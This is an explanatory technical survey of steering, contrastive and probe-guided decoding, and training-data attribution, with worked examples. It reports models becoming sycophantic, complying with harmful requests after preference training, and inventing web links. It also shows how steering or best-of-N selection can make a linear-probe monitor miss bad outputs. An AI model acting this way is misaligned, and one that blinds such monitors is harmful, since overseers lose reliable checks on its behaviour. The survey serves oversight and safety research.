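Developers can also steer a model during training. Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits such as flattery, and software builds them from a plain description of the trait. Developers can use them to filter training data. In preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper on persona vectors, developers instead keep the data and, counterintuitively, add the unwanted trait's vector while the model trains on it.

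Suppose a dataset contains useful answers written in a flattering tone. To reproduce the tone, the model's activations have to move 3 units along the flattery direction, and ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to produce that movement. If the developer adds a vector that supplies the 3 units during training, the weights don't need to change to produce them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says the added vector "relieves the model of the need to shift along that direction". After training, the developer removes the vector, and ideally the flattery disappears too. If the vector supplies only 2 units, the weights may learn to produce the third.

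Chen and colleagues tested the method on two small open models with data that encouraged malice, flattery or made-up facts. It limited the growth of these traits and lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, less than subtracting the vector after training did. The result is promising, but it comes from one team, and tests on small models give little indication of how much performance a frontier model would lose if trained this way. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) has a similar aim, but penalizes selected internal features during fine-tuning.

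Preventative steering does not reward the model for a low probe score, so it puts less pressure on the signal than training against a probe. It could still leave a blind spot, because a trait can show up along many directions, as the probes for deceptive arguments did, and one vector covers only one of them. If the weights learned the trait along another direction, a monitor based on the same vector could miss what the steering failed to prevent. It is also uncertain how long such vectors stay accurate. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models with persona vectors, leaves open whether its map of their traits still holds after fine-tuning.

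### What steering does to a probe's score

When the developer adds αv at the layer a linear probe reads, the probe's score of w · h + b becomes

new score = w · h + b + α(w · v)

If b = 0 and the threshold is 0, the probe flags a text with w · h = 2. Steering with w · v = 1 and α = −3 changes the score to 2 − 3 = −1, so the probe no longer flags the text. The unwanted behaviour may or may not stop, depending on how later layers process the changed activation, which the formula does not describe. If the behaviour persists, the monitor now misses it.

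A shift this large is easy to produce. When v is the difference between two average activations, w · v is the difference between the probe's average scores for the two groups. Setting α to −1 therefore gives the bad cases the same average score as the good ones. This holds for any linear probe at that layer, however it was trained. In the earlier two-number example of a probe for false claims, w and the steering vector are both (2, 1), so w · v is 5. Subtracting the vector once lowers the average score of false claims from 2.5 to −2.5, well below the threshold.

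Using a different direction from the steering vector gives a probe little protection from it. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions, adjusting the strength of each so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was closer to the probe end of the range than the one that steered best. But a useful probe gives the two groups different average scores, so the dot product of the probe direction and the steering vector, w · v, cannot be zero if the vector was built from the same groups. Only vectors for unrelated behaviours, such as writing shorter answers, are likely to leave the probe's score unchanged, and a developer can check by calculating w · v before using one.

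### Recalibrating the monitor, or removing the vector

In the simplest case, the developer adds the same αv to every activation the probe reads. Every score then shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of texts and the AUROC stay the same, and the developer can correct for the shift by moving the threshold. In the example with α = −3, lowering the threshold from 0 to −3 restores every flag the probe would have raised on the same texts without steering.

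Real systems are rarely this simple. Bajwa and Poesio found that steering can work best at a much earlier layer than detection does. The vector's effect then passes through several layers before the probe reads it, and it can change from one text to the next. The effect also changes between texts when the steering strength varies with the activation, as it did in Astra's edit. If effective steering pushes activations outside their natural range, the probe scores inputs unlike anything in its training data. The developer therefore needs to measure the probe's true and false positive rates again, on labelled outputs from the steered model.

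Steering at run time does not change the weights, so an overseer has a simpler option. They can save the steered model's text and run it through the same model without the vector. The probe then scores the activations that the original model would have produced for that text. This takes one extra pass and works only if the overseer knows that steering was on. It would not work after preventative steering, because training has changed the weights. For Astra's edit, the overseer would need the original weights.

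A probe that reads a layer before the first steered one avoids the problem, since the vector can't change what earlier layers compute from a given text. But the probe can't detect the vector's effect on later layers, so it might keep flagging outputs that steering has corrected.

### Testing the behaviour itself

Recalibrating a probe can't show whether steering worked. If steering worked, a lowered threshold produces false alarms, but if it failed, the old threshold misses bad outputs. Only a test of the model's behaviour can distinguish these cases. To measure the risk directly, one could run the same monitor on the model with and without the vector and compare how much bad behaviour it misses. Related experiments give good reason to expect that a monitor's scores can fail to match the model's behaviour.

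Bajwa and Poesio measured whether steering changed the model's perception of a text and whether it changed the model's behaviour, and found that the two measures can disagree outright. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports a similar gap in speech recognition. In OpenAI's Whisper, a probe for the speaker's sex or gender was most accurate at layer 9, while steering helped most at layer 23. Across the layers, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004. For speakers' ages in another model, HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, so a probe's accuracy sometimes does indicate where steering will help, but only testing the output could show which case applied.

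Asking a steered model about itself is a poor substitute for testing its behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors in nine ways for four open models. They applied each vector at the same strength while a model answered questionnaires about risk and during two risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed the model's answers were largely separate from those that changed its actions. A vector could make a model describe itself as cautious without making it act cautiously, so a developer who checked only the questionnaire would wrongly conclude that the steering had worked.

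## How do contrastive and probe-guided decoding improve answers?

Developers can also improve answers without changing any activations, by changing how a program picks each token from the probabilities the model computes. This step is called decoding, and the simplest rule is to take the most probable token every time. Contrastive decoding compares two predictions before choosing a token, while probe-guided decoding uses a probe's score to choose or correct the output. Neither method changes the model's weights or its activations on a given text, so a probe gives that text the same score as before. But the user sees different text, and if a probe helped to choose it, the remaining errors tend to be ones the probe misses.

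### Comparing a strong model with a weak one

Text becomes short and repetitive when a program always picks the most probable word, and it can wander off topic when the program picks at random. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, started from the observation that small models have these faults more often than large ones. They ran a large model and a small one on the same text and favoured words that the large model rated much higher than the small one did. The method needs no training and has two rules:

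1. Keep a word only if p_strong ≥ α × max p_strong.
2. Among the words that remain, choose the one with the largest log p_strong − log p_weak.

Here p_strong and p_weak are the probabilities that the two models give a word, and max p_strong is the strong model's probability for its top word. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1. Suppose there are three candidates:

| Word | p_strong | p_weak | Difference in logs | Above the cutoff? |
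|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.25 | Yes |
| C | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 2.30 | No |

The cutoff is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04. Always taking the most probable word would give A. Contrastive decoding gives B, which is almost as likely as A under the strong model and much less likely under the weak one. C has the largest difference between the models, but its probability under the strong model is only 0.001, so the cutoff removes it.

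The cutoff prevents mistakes such as choosing the nonsense token "NetMessage", which had the largest difference of any token in one of Li and colleagues' examples, despite a probability of about three in a billion under the strong model. The cutoff also keeps obvious words from being passed over. After "unic", both models give about 99% to the ending that makes "unicorn", so the difference is close to zero. But no other token reaches a tenth of that probability, so the right ending is the only candidate left.

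Human raters judging coherence preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, a common method that picks randomly from the more probable words. The best weaker model to contrast with the strong one was usually the smallest in the same family. A much cruder model, based on counts of short word sequences, hurt quality because its errors were too different from the strong model's.

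When the weak model is good at the task, the subtraction removes some of the strong model's skill. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) paired larger LLaMA models with the 7-billion-parameter version. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 65-billion-parameter model scored 51.2% alone and 44.0% with the contrast. *LightReasoner* (2025) also lists the need for a large gap in ability between the two models as a limit of the method.

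Newer versions often soften the comparison. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, choose words by

score = (1 + λ) log p_strong − λ log p_weak

where λ sets the strength of the contrast. In the example above, A narrowly beats B when λ is 0.1 (−0.916 against −0.925), but B wins clearly when λ is 0.5 (−0.42 against −0.92). C loses at both strengths even without a cutoff, because the strong model's low opinion of it still counts.

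Running a second model makes contrastive decoding slower than ordinary decoding. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 6.95 milliseconds per step, and its 1-billion-parameter partner added 3.83. The team reduced the delay with a small drafting network that proposes several tokens at once for the two models to check together. This made contrastive decoding 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast on average without changing its output probabilities. But drafting speeds up ordinary decoding too. On GSM8K, ordinary decoding with the same drafting network ran at 2.55 times the speed of plain contrastive decoding, while contrastive decoding with drafting ran at 1.75 times. A company using contrastive decoding would therefore still give up some speed for better text.

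The weak prediction can also come from the same model. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) covers a variant that runs the model again on a noisy copy of the recording. Noise should affect the information from the audio more than the model's prior assumptions, so subtracting the noisy prediction should reduce the influence of those assumptions. Another variant saves time by applying the contrast only when the model is uncertain about the next token.

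### DoLa: comparing layers of one model

DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) replaces the weak model with an early layer of the strong one. Each layer adds to a running sum, and multiplying that sum partway through by the matrix the model normally applies at the end gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. For each token, DoLa picks the candidate layer whose prediction differs most from the final one, uses that prediction as p_weak, and applies the same cutoff and subtraction.

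Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State. The probability of "Seattle", a plausible wrong answer, stays about the same from layer to layer, while the probability of "Olympia", the right answer, grows in the later layers. Subtracting the early prediction therefore favours "Olympia".

DoLa needs activations from the middle of the network, so it is an application of interpretability. Contrastive decoding with two models uses only their output probabilities, so it doesn't require looking inside either model.

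In the original experiments, Chuang and colleagues tested four sizes of LLaMA on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat popular misconceptions. Their method raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness by 12 to 17 percentage points, and decoding took only 1% to 8% longer. Contrasting two models also made answers more truthful, but often by avoiding the question. With that approach, the 33-billion-parameter model answered "I have no comment" more than 60% of the time.

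DoLa has not held up well on later models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested it on ten models from seven families and searched for the best settings for each. The table gives the percentage of TruthfulQA questions on which a model preferred the one correct answer:

| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 |
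| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 |

Da Silva and colleagues also found a flaw in the original scoring. Chuang and colleagues had added up raw differences across an answer's tokens without first converting them to probabilities, which can favour or penalise an answer for its length. On a second TruthfulQA measure, which allows several correct answers, correcting this flaw lowered Llama 1's score with DoLa from 64% to 52%, still well above the 41% without DoLa.

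Da Silva and colleagues found that DoLa did not change Mistral 7B's score on the measure in the table, but in a more recent paper, *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) report that it raised the score from 30.8% to 35.1%. They followed the original evaluation protocol, so the scoring flaw may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because correcting the flaw left Llama 1's gain on this measure intact. Sakai and colleagues also tested a new way to choose the early layer, which compares the earlier tokens each layer attends to. This helped a lot on some LLaMA models but made almost no difference on Mistral.

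Da Silva and colleagues have the more convincing case, because they also found a reason for the failures. DoLa relies on factual knowledge building up gradually from layer to layer. In the models they examined, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers were both very low in early layers and then rose sharply at the same layer, so the early predictions contained almost no useful information to subtract. *PruneCD* (2025) describes the same weakness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where DoLa often picks the earliest layer available and the contrast has little effect. It instead compares the model with a copy of itself with some layers removed.

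Confident errors are particularly hard to fix this way. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 settings of layer contrast on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers, requiring that at least 97% of the correct answers stay correct. The best settings produced a net gain of only two to four correct answers. In one Qwen model, a strong contrast left just 1% of the correct answers intact. Sadeghi and Becker found that steering also did little for confident errors.

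### Library support and commercial use

Trying DoLa used to take one extra setting in the Transformers library. Hugging Face's *Generation strategies*, an earlier guide, recommends contrasting late layers for short factual answers and early layers for long reasoning, and advises against using DoLa on small models such as GPT-2. Hugging Face's *Generation*, the documentation for version 5.11, no longer lists DoLa as a built-in method. Users can still load it from *dola*, a separate repository that Hugging Face staff uploaded, but developers are less likely to come across it.

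Contrastive decoding still has no documented commercial use. The closest example is SuperDataScience's *use contrastive search to get human quality llm outputs* (2023), which recommends contrastive search based on experience at Nebula, a machine learning company. Contrastive search is a different method that reduces repetition by penalizing tokens that are too similar to earlier ones, without using a weak model or early layer. The weak results on newer models also give companies little reason to adopt DoLa.

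### Three ways to use a probe while a model writes

Contrastive decoding relies on a general difference between good and bad predictions, whereas a probe can target a specific fault, such as a false claim. A developer can use the probe's score at three points.

**Scoring each next word.** *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, defines guided decoding as choosing the token with the highest score from a guidance function. With a probe for false claims, the function could be

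score = log p(word) − λ × probe score

Suppose one word has a probability of 0.5 and a probe score of 2, and another has a probability of 0.3 and a probe score of −1. Subtracting λ times the probe score from the natural log of the probability, with λ = 0.5, gives −1.69 for the first word and −0.70 for the second, so the program picks the second. The model has to process every candidate word to get its probe score before the program can choose one, which multiplies the computation.

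Judging unfinished text is also difficult. A sentence that begins "Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize in" is neither true nor false until the year appears. Hugging Face's *LettucePrevent* describes a tool with this problem, although it uses a separate detector with 68 million parameters instead of a probe. The detector's training labels came from finished answers, where a word may count as unsupported only because of what follows it. Running the detector at every step took a lot of compute, and the detector brought no measurable improvement on models that split text into tokens differently from the one it was trained for. A linear probe would need far less compute, but it would still have to judge half-finished claims.

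In best-of-N selection, the model writes N complete answers to the same question, the probe scores each one, and the program returns the answer with the best score. The probe can evaluate whole claims, and scoring takes almost no compute. However, writing N answers takes N times as much compute as writing one, and the user sees nothing until the program has chosen.

**Interrupting to correct a claim.** Here the model writes normally until a probe flags something, and extra computation goes only to the flagged claims. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built such a system for Gemma-3-12B-IT. It is part of Goodfire's RLFR, but the correction system also works on a model without RLFR training. It has four steps:

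1. One probe finds the stretches of text that make a factual claim.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is a hallucination.
3. If that probability is high, the model gets a separate prompt asking whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response.
4. Two further probes score the responses, one for retractions and one for corrections. The program can then insert the best response into the answer, and the model continues from there.

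The researchers trained these probes on labels from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims with web search. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data.

Inserting corrections into an answer also reduces hallucinations in the rest of the text. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's shorter account of the work, reports a 24.9% reduction in the model without RLFR training. A model that corrects an early mistake doesn't build on it, and the correction may also make it more careful in general. Inserting corrections carries a risk, because models see few texts full of corrections in training. Prasad and colleagues found that repeated or severe interruptions occasionally caused the rest of an answer to break down.

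### Choosing among 256 corrections

The best evidence for probe-guided selection comes from a test on Gemma without RLFR training. For each hallucination, Prasad and colleagues had the model write 256 responses. A majority vote decided whether to retract or correct the claim, and they then picked the highest-scoring response of that kind. They compared scores from the probes with Gemma's own written grades from 1 to 10, using the same sets of responses. Gemini judged whether the chosen response had dealt with the hallucination.

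With all 256 responses, the probes beat the written grades by nearly 15 percentage points. Success with the probes rose as the number of responses grew, while success with the written grades improved only slightly. Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations contain a good ranking of the responses, but that the model can't state this ranking when asked.

This reading is plausible, but the comparison favours the probes in two ways. First, a ten-point scale can't separate 256 responses. If 40 of them get a 9, the grades can't rank those 40, but a probe's scores can. Second, the probes were trained on Gemini's labels and Gemma wasn't. Some of the 15 points may therefore reflect Gemini's standards rather than knowledge that Gemma had but couldn't express. Training Gemma to write grades from the same labels would make the comparison fairer.

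This distinction matters little to a company, because the probes picked better responses without a second model reading all 256. But an overseer also cares where the remaining errors come from.

### Selecting for the probe's mistakes

Best-of-N selection leaves the weights intact, so the model learns nothing from the probe and starts afresh on the next question. But a program that always returns the answer with the best score will also find the answers that the probe overrates. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are wrong but score higher than any correct answer. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one appears among N answers is

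1 − 0.99^N

If a model makes a particular mistake once in a hundred attempts, the chance that at least one answer contains it is 1% for one answer, 27.5% for 32 and about 92% for 256. The program picks such an answer whenever one appears, so with 256 answers the mistake becomes the usual result, although nobody has trained the model.

Selection also removes ordinary errors, so whether it helps overall depends on N. Suppose that another 30% of answers are wrong in ways the probe detects, and the remaining 69% are correct. The final answer is then wrong if an overrated answer appears, or if all N answers are ordinary errors:

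| Answers written | Chance that an overrated answer appears | Chance that the final answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 31.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| 32 | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 92.4% |

Selecting from four answers works much better than generating only one, but selecting from more than about 37 does more harm than good. A developer who tested only small numbers of answers would see a large improvement and might wrongly expect more answers to help further.

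With Gemma, however, success with the probes was still higher at 256 responses than at smaller numbers, so overrated responses must have been much rarer than 1% for most of the claims. This is good evidence that these probes remain useful under a fair amount of selection. It is weaker evidence about errors that the probes share with Gemini, because Gemini both supplied the training labels and judged the results. If Gemini wrongly judged a certain kind of false correction to be correct, the probes would be trained to score it highly and the test would count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by auditing the judgments by hand.

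Best-of-N selection can make any particular answer at most N times as likely, because it only chooses among N answers the model has written. If the model writes a dangerous answer once in a million attempts, choosing the best of 256 can return it at most 256 times in a million, however much the probe overrates it. Training against the same probe has no such limit and could make the answer common.

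Scoring each next word allows far more selection than choosing among 256 texts, because a program might choose among 10 words at each of 200 steps. Each choice also depends on the probe's score for an unfinished sentence. Interrupting only when a probe flags a claim involves less selection than either method, as long as the program doesn't then choose among hundreds of corrections.

### Why the same probe can't check its own choice

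Running a probe again on the same text after it has been used to choose an answer adds no information, because the activations and the score will be the same. The program chose that answer because its score was good. In the example with 256 answers, about 92% of the final answers are wrong, and each of those has a better probe score than any correct answer.

Interrupting creates a similar blind spot even without a choice among many answers. If a model makes 100 false claims and corrects the 80 that a probe flags, the user sees only 20. But the probe catches none of those 20, although its true positive rate on the original text was 80%. An overseer who relied on the published rate would take a lack of flags as strong evidence that the text was accurate.

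The problem affects only text that the probe helped to choose. Because the weights haven't changed, the probe's error rates still hold for answers the model writes without selection, provided the questions are similar. Scoring single answers with selection turned off therefore shows how often the model makes mistakes that the probe can detect, but not how often users see mistakes in the selected answers.

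To find that out, someone has to check a sample of the final answers by a method that wasn't used to choose them, such as looking up the claims. A separately trained probe is a weaker check, as held-out probes are in training. The developer could also record the number of candidate answers and the text of the rejected ones. If fact-checkers find the rejected answers more accurate than the chosen ones, the program is selecting for the probe's mistakes.

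DoLa and two-model contrastive decoding interfere less with a probe, because they don't use the probe's score to choose words. They still change the kind of text the model produces, so a developer should measure the probe's error rates again on that text. But there is no particular reason to expect the model's remaining errors to be ones the probe misses.

Developers can also train on the selected text, whereas the discussion so far assumes that it goes only to users. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses contrastive decoding to write training examples from which a different model can learn the skills that the contrast brings out. LightReasoner likewise uses the contrast between a strong and a weak model for training. If a developer trained a model on answers chosen by a probe, the model would learn to write such answers on the first attempt, including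 those that the probe overrates, and the N-fold limit would no longer apply.

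## How is attribution used to filter training data?

Developers can also use internal signals to decide which training data a model should not learn from. Data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given behaviour. A developer can then remove those examples, give them less weight or rewrite them, and train the model again. Retraining tests the estimate, which proves right if the retrained model behaves differently.

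### Influence functions

The direct way to find out what an example taught a model is to train the model again without it. Nobody can afford to do this for each of several hundred thousand examples. Influence functions estimate the result from one trained model, and Anthropic's *Studying large language model generalization with influence functions* (2023) scaled them up to a model with 52 billion parameters. In simplified form,

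influence = g_target · H⁻¹ g_example

Here g_example is a gradient, a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number is the rate at which the model's error on the training example rises as that weight increases. The gradient g_target is the same kind of list for an output that shows the behaviour, such as a flattering answer. Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error, so if the two gradients point the same way, training on the example also makes the flattering answer more likely, and the influence is positive.

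H is the Hessian, a table of how much each entry of the average training gradient changes when each weight changes, which describes how sharply the error curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the parts of a gradient that lie in sharply curved directions, where a single example can't move the weights far before the error on the other examples rises. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 1) and two examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 0.8). Without the Hessian, they score 1 and 0.8. If the error curves four times as sharply in the first direction as in the second, H⁻¹ divides the first number by four, so the scores become 0.25 and 0.8 and the second example ranks higher.

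The Hessian is also the hardest part to compute. For a model with 7 billion weights, it has 49 quintillion entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. Researchers use approximations instead, most often one called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and approximates the layer's curvature with two small matrices and a set of corrections. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes about 50 million numbers instead of 280 trillion. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses EK-FAC to study how models learn grammar, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses it to find influential examples worth rewriting.

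### Gradient similarity

A cheaper method leaves out the Hessian and compares the gradients directly:

score = g_target · g_example

If the target gradient is (1, 0), an example with gradient (0.8, 0.6) scores 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, and one with gradient (−0.5, 0.5) scores −0.5. A filter would remove the first example because training on it makes the unwanted output more likely, and keep the second because training on it makes that output less likely.

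Large gradients can distort the ranking. An example with gradient (8, 6) scores ten times as high as one with gradient (0.8, 0.6), even though the two gradients point in the same direction. Dividing each score by the length of the example's gradient gives both examples a score of 0.8. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* makes a similar correction to its influence scores so that a few sentences with large gradients don't dominate.

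Even this method has to compute a gradient for every training example. That takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as computing activations, which requires only a forward pass through the model.

### Filters that compare activations

Persona vectors, the steering vectors for character traits, can also predict what a dataset will teach. Chen and colleagues measured how far each training answer lies along a trait's direction, compared with the answer the model would have written itself:

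score = v · (h_training − h_own)

Here v is the trait's direction, scaled to length 1, and each h is the average activation over one of the two answers. If v for flattery is (0.6, 0.8), a training answer at (4, 3) has a projection onto v of 4.8, and the model's own answer at (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6. The score is the difference, 2.2, so training on this answer should make the model more flattering. If the model's own answer is already as flattering as the training answer, the score is zero and training on the example should change the trait little. The average score over a dataset predicts how much fine-tuning will shift the trait.

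*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches, using an influence function whose target is a concept inside the model instead of a particular output. It separated harmful from harmless training examples better than ordinary influence functions. The researchers also trained models on only the highest-ranked 10 to 20% of the data. With a dataset of insecure code, this raised the models' "evil" score from about 1% to about 10%. This is good evidence that the ranking finds examples that cause the behaviour, but the datasets were chosen because they make models misbehave.

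### Tracing a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) tests attribution more realistically, on a fault that nobody planted. It examines OLMo 2 7B, one of Ai2's open models, before and after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to train the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO, OLMo 2 complied with some harmful requests that it had refused before, when the prompt also contained an instruction about style or format.

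Xiao and Aranguri used 150 such prompts to build a vector for the change in behaviour, and then a vector for each training pair:

behaviour vector = average activation of answers after DPO − average activation of answers before DPO

pair vector = activation of the preferred answer − activation of the rejected answer

They computed all the activations with the model from before DPO and ranked the pairs by how closely the two vectors pointed the same way. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. They then changed the data, repeated the training and tested the new models on 120 prompts from real conversations:

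| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from the worst four of the 20 models that wrote it | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not lower scores for maths or following instructions, and it did not make the model refuse harmless requests more often. Swapping the answers slightly lowered accuracy in maths. The probe also beat a gradient method and a language model judge, except when the fewest pairs were removed, where both did better. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run over the whole dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

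### The Olmo study and *Anatomy of Post-Training*

Xiao and Aranguri already knew which behaviour they were looking for. Another Goodfire project, described in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), tried to predict what a dataset would teach before anyone trained on it. Goodfire announced the paper in *Predictive Data Debugging*. A September article from Ai2 describes the same experiments, with comments from two of the researchers, so it does not independently confirm Goodfire's results.

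The study analyses Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 made for Olmo 3. Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's ordinary example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and fitted a sparse autoencoder to the resulting model. They used the autoencoder to record which concepts appear in each preferred and rejected answer. They then grouped similar pairs and compared each group with the rest of the data.

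In a hypothetical group of crime-fiction prompts, 10% of the preferred answers and 50% of the rejected ones contain a refusal, while for other prompts refusals are equally common in both. The difference for the crime-fiction group is −40 percentage points, so the method predicts that training will make the model refuse such prompts less often. To remove chance patterns, the researchers split the data in half and kept a prediction only if the difference had the same sign in both halves.

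The predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in how much the concepts actually changed in the model's answers after training (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method predicts which concepts will change for a given type of prompt. Its R² was lower, at 0.58, partly because many of these prompt types make up only about 0.1% of the data. Both figures come from prompts in Dolci, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of prompts.

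The analysis turned up several behaviours that Ai2 presumably did not intend to teach:

| What preference training strengthened | Pairs the team traced it to | After the best fix |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | The preferred answer complied, often within a fictional story | More refusals, most consistently with a changed reward |
| Inventing web links | Requests for resources on sensitive topics | Reliable but partial reduction |
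| Flattery about physics | Nonsensical or pseudo-profound physics questions | No reliable reduction |
| Vulgar fan fiction | The preferred answer wrote the scene and the other declined | No reliable reduction |
| Naming the benchmark a question comes from | Answers containing details of benchmarks | No reliable reduction |

The fan fiction includes a group of stories in which characters pass gas beside a pond and kill the fish. Developers would be unlikely to write a test for this. Attribution is useful for oversight here because it revealed behaviour that the developer had not found by other means.

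Researchers could trace harmful compliance to particular pairs only because Ai2 publishes both answers in every pair, along with its training recipes and intermediate models. Ai2 says the pairs explain part of the decline in safety, a more careful claim than saying they caused it.

### Which fixes worked?

Bhalla and colleagues compared four fixes: filtering the data, subtracting a concept's score from the training reward, steering the model during training (much as in preventative steering), and adding prompts that asked for the unwanted behaviour so that the model would not learn it as a general habit.

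In a first test, researchers rewrote about 5% of the data to contain a known fault. Training on one version made a model mention goblins in about half its answers. All four fixes greatly reduced these mentions. Filtering, which here removed individual words, was less reliable for broad traits such as overconfidence, probably because no single word expresses them.

Formatting was easier to measure precisely because a program can count bold text and emojis exactly. Word filtering and the changed reward brought formatting close to its level before DPO, usually with little loss of general ability. But a linear probe trained to find bold text often detected heavy formatting in general, so filtering with it also reduced emojis and tables. Filters based on the sparse autoencoder were more selective but removed less of the formatting they targeted.

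The team tested how four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters responded to harmful requests. Three were trained on Dolci and the largest on Ai2's older Tülu 3 data. Ordinary preference training improved general ability but made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. It also made them refuse fewer harmless ones, which is an improvement. Changing the reward was the only fix that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of the gain in general ability. Filtering can't make a model refuse more than it did before, because it can only stop the model from learning to comply.

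Goodfire's announcement is more positive about filtering. It says that training on the "debugged dataset" improves both safety and performance, although it also says that the fixes may change the training instead of the data. The paper's comparison is better evidence, and in it changing the reward worked better than filtering. Changing the reward makes the internal signal a training target.

Another limit is that filtering the data for one training stage may not remove behavior the model learned in an earlier one. In the fan fiction case, the researchers searched for text patterns and removed the matching preference pairs, but preference training still made the model somewhat more likely to write the stories. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the data for the earlier supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage.

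### When every example contributes a little

Filtering fails when no small set of examples is responsible for a behaviour. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often Olmo 3 7B gives up a correct answer when a user objects. The rate rose from 12% before preference training to 32% after. They used Xiao and Aranguri's method to remove as many as 60,000 preference pairs, but the rate hardly changed.

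None of the preference pairs shows a model giving in to a mistaken user. But in about half the dataset, a large Qwen model wrote every preferred answer and a small one wrote every rejected answer, and the large model gives in 22.5 times as often as the small one. Blank and colleagues argue that each pair slightly reflects this difference. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in this part of the data, the trained model gave in 0.6% of the time instead of 35%.

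About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs of this kind were also enough to produce the full effect. Removing 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs still leaves 200,000, so a filter would have to remove most of the dataset to make a difference. Having models with similar rates of sycophancy write the two sides of each pair would be more practical. This fits the OLMo 2 result, where removing whole sources worked better than removing individual pairs.

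Fel and colleagues repeated the filtering with their own vector. Removing 30,000 pairs reduced sycophancy by a small but statistically significant amount. The words that most strongly activated the vector looked much like those that activated random directions. Filtering also made the model learn less from preference training overall, much as a lower learning rate would.

The choice of behavioural test matters too. Bhalla and colleagues found that preference training on Dolci barely changed sycophancy on standard tests, while Blank and colleagues found that it more than doubled sycophancy in two-turn conversations. One study used Llama and the other used Olmo, so the tests may not explain the whole gap. But a developer who ran only the standard tests might have seen no reason to examine the data.

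### Is anyone using attribution commercially?

Goodfire sells attribution through Silico, but no company is known to have used it to filter a commercial model's training data. The retrained models in the Olmo study are experiments, and Ai2 has not announced an Olmo release trained on the filtered data. Goodfire has published a viewer for the Dolci analysis, so outsiders can read the pairs behind a prediction.

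Most other known uses are academic. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a search for the documents from which a model learned to reason about people's beliefs and intentions. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces parts of models, rather than behaviours, to training data. In two OLMo models, some attention components continue repeated patterns, and the training texts that influenced them most included repeated templates, tables and code.

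Attribution estimates what a particular model would learn from a text, whereas ordinary quality filters judge whether the text looks good or bad. Companies filter their training data, but their use of ordinary filters is not evidence that they use attribution. Removing duplicates, blocking certain websites and scoring text with a separate classifier do not require looking inside the model being trained. Neither does dropping text that a small model predicts poorly, which uses only output probabilities.

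Attribution has to compete with these simpler filters on results and cost. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate attribution by whether it improves decisions about training data, and that its distinctive benefit is explanation. Using a $30 probe instead of a $500 judge saves a trivial amount for a large developer. The saving would matter more for a dataset a thousand times as large, where the costs at the same rates would be about $30,000 and $500,000. A company might also pay to learn why a model got worse, which a quality filter can't explain.

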